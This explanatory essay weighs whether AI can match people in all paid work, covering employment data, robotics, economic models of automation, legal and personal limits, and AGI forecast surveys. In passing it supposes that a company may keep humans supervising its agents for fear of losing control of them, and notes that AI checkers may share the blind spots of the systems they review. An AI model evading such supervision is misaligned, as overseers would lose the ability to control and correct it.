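AI does not match people across all paid work, but the fact that employers haven't replaced their staff with it is weak evidence for this. Even if AI did match people, employers might keep their staff because they don't know what it can do, it costs more, the law restricts its use or they can't reorganise quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied had a deadline and unlimited tools, and it still took ten months to reach its target. Most of the employment figures end in the summer of 2026 or earlier, before the best score on the Remote Labor Index reached 41.3%, so they can't show how employers will respond to models that good.

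Even machines that matched people might not reduce employment at once. If they made software cheaper, customers might order so much more of it that firms kept all their programmers to supervise the machines.

The argument is stronger when these obstacles are small. Anthropic has its own models, skilled staff and an interest in faster research, yet it still has people directing or supervising the work. This is fairly good evidence that Claude couldn't do all of that research alone in August 2026. It isn't conclusive, because a company worried about losing control of its agents has a reason to keep people involved even where they don't improve the work.

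A tool can be worth using long before it can replace its user, so firms' quick adoption of AI doesn't show that it is as good as their staff. Accountants, for example, took up spreadsheets quickly, even though a spreadsheet couldn't do an accountant's job.

People may also use AI because they have to. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. By the end of their study, about 90% of pull requests at the company they studied were labeled as written by AI. Developers there still chose what to ask for, and people reviewed 68% of the results.

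Falling employment among young workers doesn't show that AI can match their ability either. A manager may stop hiring juniors because AI does the routine third of their work and her senior staff can absorb the rest, or because she expects next year's models to do more. To show that AI had matched the juniors, she would have to give it their whole job, including asking questions and learning from mistakes, and find after a year that the work was at least as good.

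## Work that needs a body, legal responsibility or a person

The tests and company records described so far mostly concern work done on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking requires a body, but some paid work does, such as mending a pipe. Other work needs a person because the law requires one or the customer wants one. To match people in *all* paid work, machines would have to match them in these kinds of work too.

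### How much work the digital tests leave out

Mertens and colleagues took their text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which also records each occupation's physical demands. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used O\*NET to estimate how many American jobs people could do entirely from home. They ruled a job out if, for example, most people in it work outdoors every day, or if handling and moving objects is very important to it. That left 37% of jobs, which paid 46% of all wages. The other 63% involve something a remote worker can't do.

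That 54% includes pay for tasks that don't require a worker to be there. It counts a nurse's whole salary, for example, although she spends part of her day reading charts. If people in these jobs spend half their time on tasks that require their presence, those tasks account for about 27% of wages. But the 54% also leaves out most teaching, which Dingel and Neiman counted as work that people can do from home, even though many parents want a teacher in the room. A reasonable guess is that tasks requiring a worker's presence account for a quarter to a half of wages.

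### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built elaborate machinery in the brain for these tasks. It has had little time to improve abstract reasoning, which is much more recent. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes. We find long division hard because we are bad at it, and we think picking up a cup is easy because we are unaware of most of the processing involved.

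This explains well why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it is a less reliable guide to what machines will do next. Hearts evolved before hands, yet a mechanical pump can stand in for a heart. Sight is ancient too, and by about 2015 computers labelled the ImageNet photographs with roughly as few mistakes as people. People also tend to choose examples that fit the paradox, and rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

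### What robots could do in 2025

Driving is probably the physical job that machines do best. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. In a December 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it doesn't decide who files a claim. The cars stay within areas the company has mapped, and staff can advise a car in unclear situations. The cars also don't do a taxi driver's other physical work, such as carrying luggage to the door.

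Homes are harder for robots because every kitchen is different and almost everything in it can move. In 2025 researchers at Stanford ran the BEHAVIOR challenge, in which teams wrote programs to make a simulated robot do 50 household chores, such as putting away Halloween decorations. The winning entry scored about 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. This score is a better guide to what robots can do than a company's video, because the organisers scored every entry by the same rules. But a simulation can't fully reproduce wet plates or crumpled cloth, so a real robot might do worse.

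These results may already be out of date, given how quickly scores on the Remote Labor Index rose over the following year.

### Thinking, hardware or data

When a robot fails at a task, having a person operate it by remote control can show whether its body or its program is at fault. If the person succeeds with the same arms and cameras, the hardware isn't the obstacle. Surgeons stitch tissue through robotic arms, and engineers steer robots through chores such as folding shirts to collect training data. For some nursing work, however, the hardware probably is an obstacle, because nurses find veins partly by feel and most robot hands have little sense of touch.

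A lack of computing power is a less obvious explanation. Bara (2025) estimates in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that a language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations for a reasoning task, while a robot needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second to move skilfully. These figures aren't comparable, because the first looks like the number of operations needed to produce a single token. A model that produces 100 tokens a second would use 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, which reaches the bottom of the range for robots. A single B200 chip is also fast enough for the lower part of that range.

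Data seems to be the bigger problem. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody has recorded what people's fingers do all day. The BEHAVIOR challenge gave teams about 1,200 hours of demonstrations, which is about how long a child is awake in 100 days. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence found that its robots did better in unfamiliar homes when they had trained in more homes. After training in about 100 homes, they did nearly as well as a robot that had trained in the test home. The company ran the experiment itself, but the result suggests that more varied data would help.

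For ordinary chores, a robot's main limit seems to be what its controlling program has had a chance to learn, and for delicate work the hand matters too. Neither is a limit in principle, because companies can pay people to collect data and can build better hands, though both take much longer than copying text from the internet.

### When a machine can do the job but costs too much

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a simple formula for how people and computers contribute to a task:

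*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

Here *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is human labour and *Q* is the computing power used on the task. α is the amount of computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. If α is infinite, no amount of computing power can replace a person. For physical work, *Q* also includes the energy the machines need.

Suppose α for cleaning hotel rooms is 40, so that replacing an hour of a cleaner's work takes 40 units. If the hotel buys 400 units and employs cleaners for 90 hours, it gets 90 + 400/40 = 100 hours of cleaning. If a unit costs £1, an hour of machine cleaning costs £40. A cleaner costs £15 an hour, so the hotel should employ cleaners for all 100 hours, even though the machine can do the work. The machine is worth using only if α times the price of a unit is less than the wage. If α falls by 20% a year, the machine becomes cheaper than a cleaner in the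 fifth year, when an hour of its work costs about £13.

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do all work with a finite amount of computing power. A hotel cleaning machine that costs more than human cleaners would meet that definition for cleaning, but not the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

The price of computing power also depends on what else people could do with it. If a drug company will pay £3 for each unit, the hotel has to pay that much too, so it keeps its cleaners for longer.

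In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that many tasks cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people will still make financial sense decades from now, even if automation costs halve every year. Twenty years of halving would cut a cost to about a millionth, so this can only apply to tasks that are extremely expensive to automate relative to the labour saved. An example might be developing a special system for one small bakery to save its staff a few minutes a day checking ingredients.

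Costs can also fall quickly. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computing power would have. They cited the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a task where spending more on computing had helped little, since the best AI scored only 16% in August 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the test's successor. But better algorithms don't make motors and batteries cheaper, so the cost of automating physical work may not fall as quickly.

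### When physical work is the bottleneck

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if more of that work is done or it becomes enormously valuable. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests this may include arts and crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

He shows that if α is finite for all work and computing power keeps growing, machines will eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose machines did all the accounting and people did all the plumbing. Accounting would keep growing while plumbing stayed the same, so an extra hour of plumbing would become more valuable until it was worth using machines for that too. People could still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and their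 share of total income would shrink towards zero.

Bara changes the result by adding the assumption that some essential physical tasks can't be automated at all, which he models by making α infinite for them. Restrepo's α can already differ from task to task, so Bara wrongly presents this change as dropping an assumption that all tasks are equally hard to automate.

In his example, output is the square root of desk work times physical work:

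| Desk work | Physical work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If only people can do the physical work and their number is fixed, a hundredfold increase in desk work raises output only tenfold. In a competitive market, the physical workers receive half of all income however much desk work the machines do, so their pay also rises tenfold. Physical work could limit output much more than this, as it does in the formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software.

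Bara also considers a case where α is finite but ten million times larger for physical work than for desk work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines can take over desk work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because he gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² operations per second but uses 10²² per *year* in his example, which is too low by a factor of about 30 million. With the correct yearly total and his other numbers, machines could take over physical work in about six years.

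It is also hard to see how α could be infinite for work that people already do. A human body fixes pipes on roughly 100 watts, so no law of nature rules out doing such work within the limits Bara mentions on energy and on how fast a robot can react. An artificial system that does the same might still be impossible to build in practice.

Robots that could do the work might still be scarce, because each one needs a factory, motors and a battery, while a developer can copy a program in minutes. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) therefore expect the supply of computers and robots to limit growth once AI can do all the thinking, and they suggest that a shortage of robots may temporarily benefit manual workers. According to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*, Anthropic researcher Tao Lin thinks that AI better than the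 best human experts in almost every field could be only 15 months away, but he expects a considerable delay before it causes mass unemployment, partly because there aren't enough robots.

### Work that the law reserves for people

In many countries, only a licensed doctor may prescribe certain medicines, only a qualified auditor may sign off a large company's accounts, and only a judge may send someone to prison. A program might write a better judgment than a judge does, but it would not be legally binding.

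Such laws exist partly to make sure that somebody answers for mistakes. An auditor is careful because she knows a regulator can take away her licence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI makes it cheap to produce work, the scarce and valuable service will be checking it and accepting liability for it. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker, which firms may be tempted to use, may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

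Someone can accept liability without doing the work, though. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, the company that runs it can pay the damages. A law that requires a human signature may also protect few jobs. Suppose a surveyor used to write two reports a day and now signs twenty that a machine has written. The machine hasn't matched her if she regularly finds serious mistakes in them, but if she never finds anything to correct, it probably has, and she keeps her job only because of a law that a government could change without any advance in engineering.

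### Work that buyers want a person to do

Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work that computing power can't replace, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Chess is an especially clear case, because people still pay to watch human champions even though today's programs are far stronger than any person.

Restrepo suspects that people would insist on a human less often than they think. He imagines an AI that does everything the world's best therapists do, is always available and never gets tired. He asks whether an anxious patient would still insist on seeing a person, and whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch". He concludes that we can treat personal work as having a high α, because enough computing power makes up for whatever the machine lacks. This is convincing for the sick child, since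 what the parents want is for the child to recover. It doesn't work for sport, because a motorbike is already faster than any sprinter and more speed wouldn't get it into the Olympic 100 metres.

Worship seems closer to sport. In 2023 Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported randomly assigning worshippers at a Taoist temple to hear a sermon from a robot or a human preacher. Those who heard the robot found their preacher less credible and showed less religious commitment afterwards. A preacher persuades people partly because she seems to believe what she says and live by it.

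If people don't want a machine that performs identically to a person, whether it has matched the person depends on why they don't want it. A patient who refuses a robot nurse because she expects it to drop her is predicting that its care will be worse. If the robot turns out to be safe, it has matched the nurse in that respect, and she may change her mind. Another patient might be happy with the robot's care as long as he believed it came from a person, but object when he found out. The robot has then matched the nurse's performance, but he wanted somebody to choose to sit with him, and deceiving him doesn't give him that.

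The claim that machines match people in all paid work is therefore false if taken literally, and will stay false as long as anyone pays for work because a human does it. But this is not evidence that brains have abilities that machines must lack. It also matters little for growth, because the economy can grow without more athletes. Thompson and colleagues suggest defining AGI as the ability to do *enough* kinds of work for output to grow without limit, which need not include sport.

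### Why forecasts for tasks and occupations differ

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers expect machines to be able to do all tasks decades before they can take over all occupations. The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

| Survey year | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

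AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, about 10% of the people invited replied, leaving 1,580 answers to analyse, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date for occupations to full automation of labour requiring economic deployment as well as ability. The survey's wording doesn't support this, because AI Impacts counts an occupation as automatable when people *could* build machines to do it better and more cheaply.

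Grace and colleagues suggested that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The order of the questions may help to explain why. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they had to name one likely to be among the last to be automatable, which probably made them think of hard cases. People also tend to underestimate how demanding "every" is. If each of 100 kinds of work had a 95% chance of being automatable by 2042, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be is only 0.6%. They aren't independent, because one breakthrough could affect many jobs, but someone who considers jobs one at a time is more likely to notice how demanding "every" is.

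The statistical method also adds uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If a respondent's three probabilities are all below 50%, the year her curve reaches 50% depends on the shape of curve the analysts chose. This is more likely with distant dates such as 2098. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations therefore doesn't measure how much longer physical or personal work will take to automate.

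The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, leaves physical work out. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of the others, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

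The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' median forecasts imply even odds by about 2057.

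Oddly, this panel gives a later date for non-physical work than AI Impacts' respondents gave for all tasks. The two groups are different people, and the panel's definition requires more than average professional skill. The panel may also be too cautious. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that the longest software tasks a model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year would take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But METR's tasks are done on a computer, so this doesn't show whether forecasts about robots are too cautious as well.
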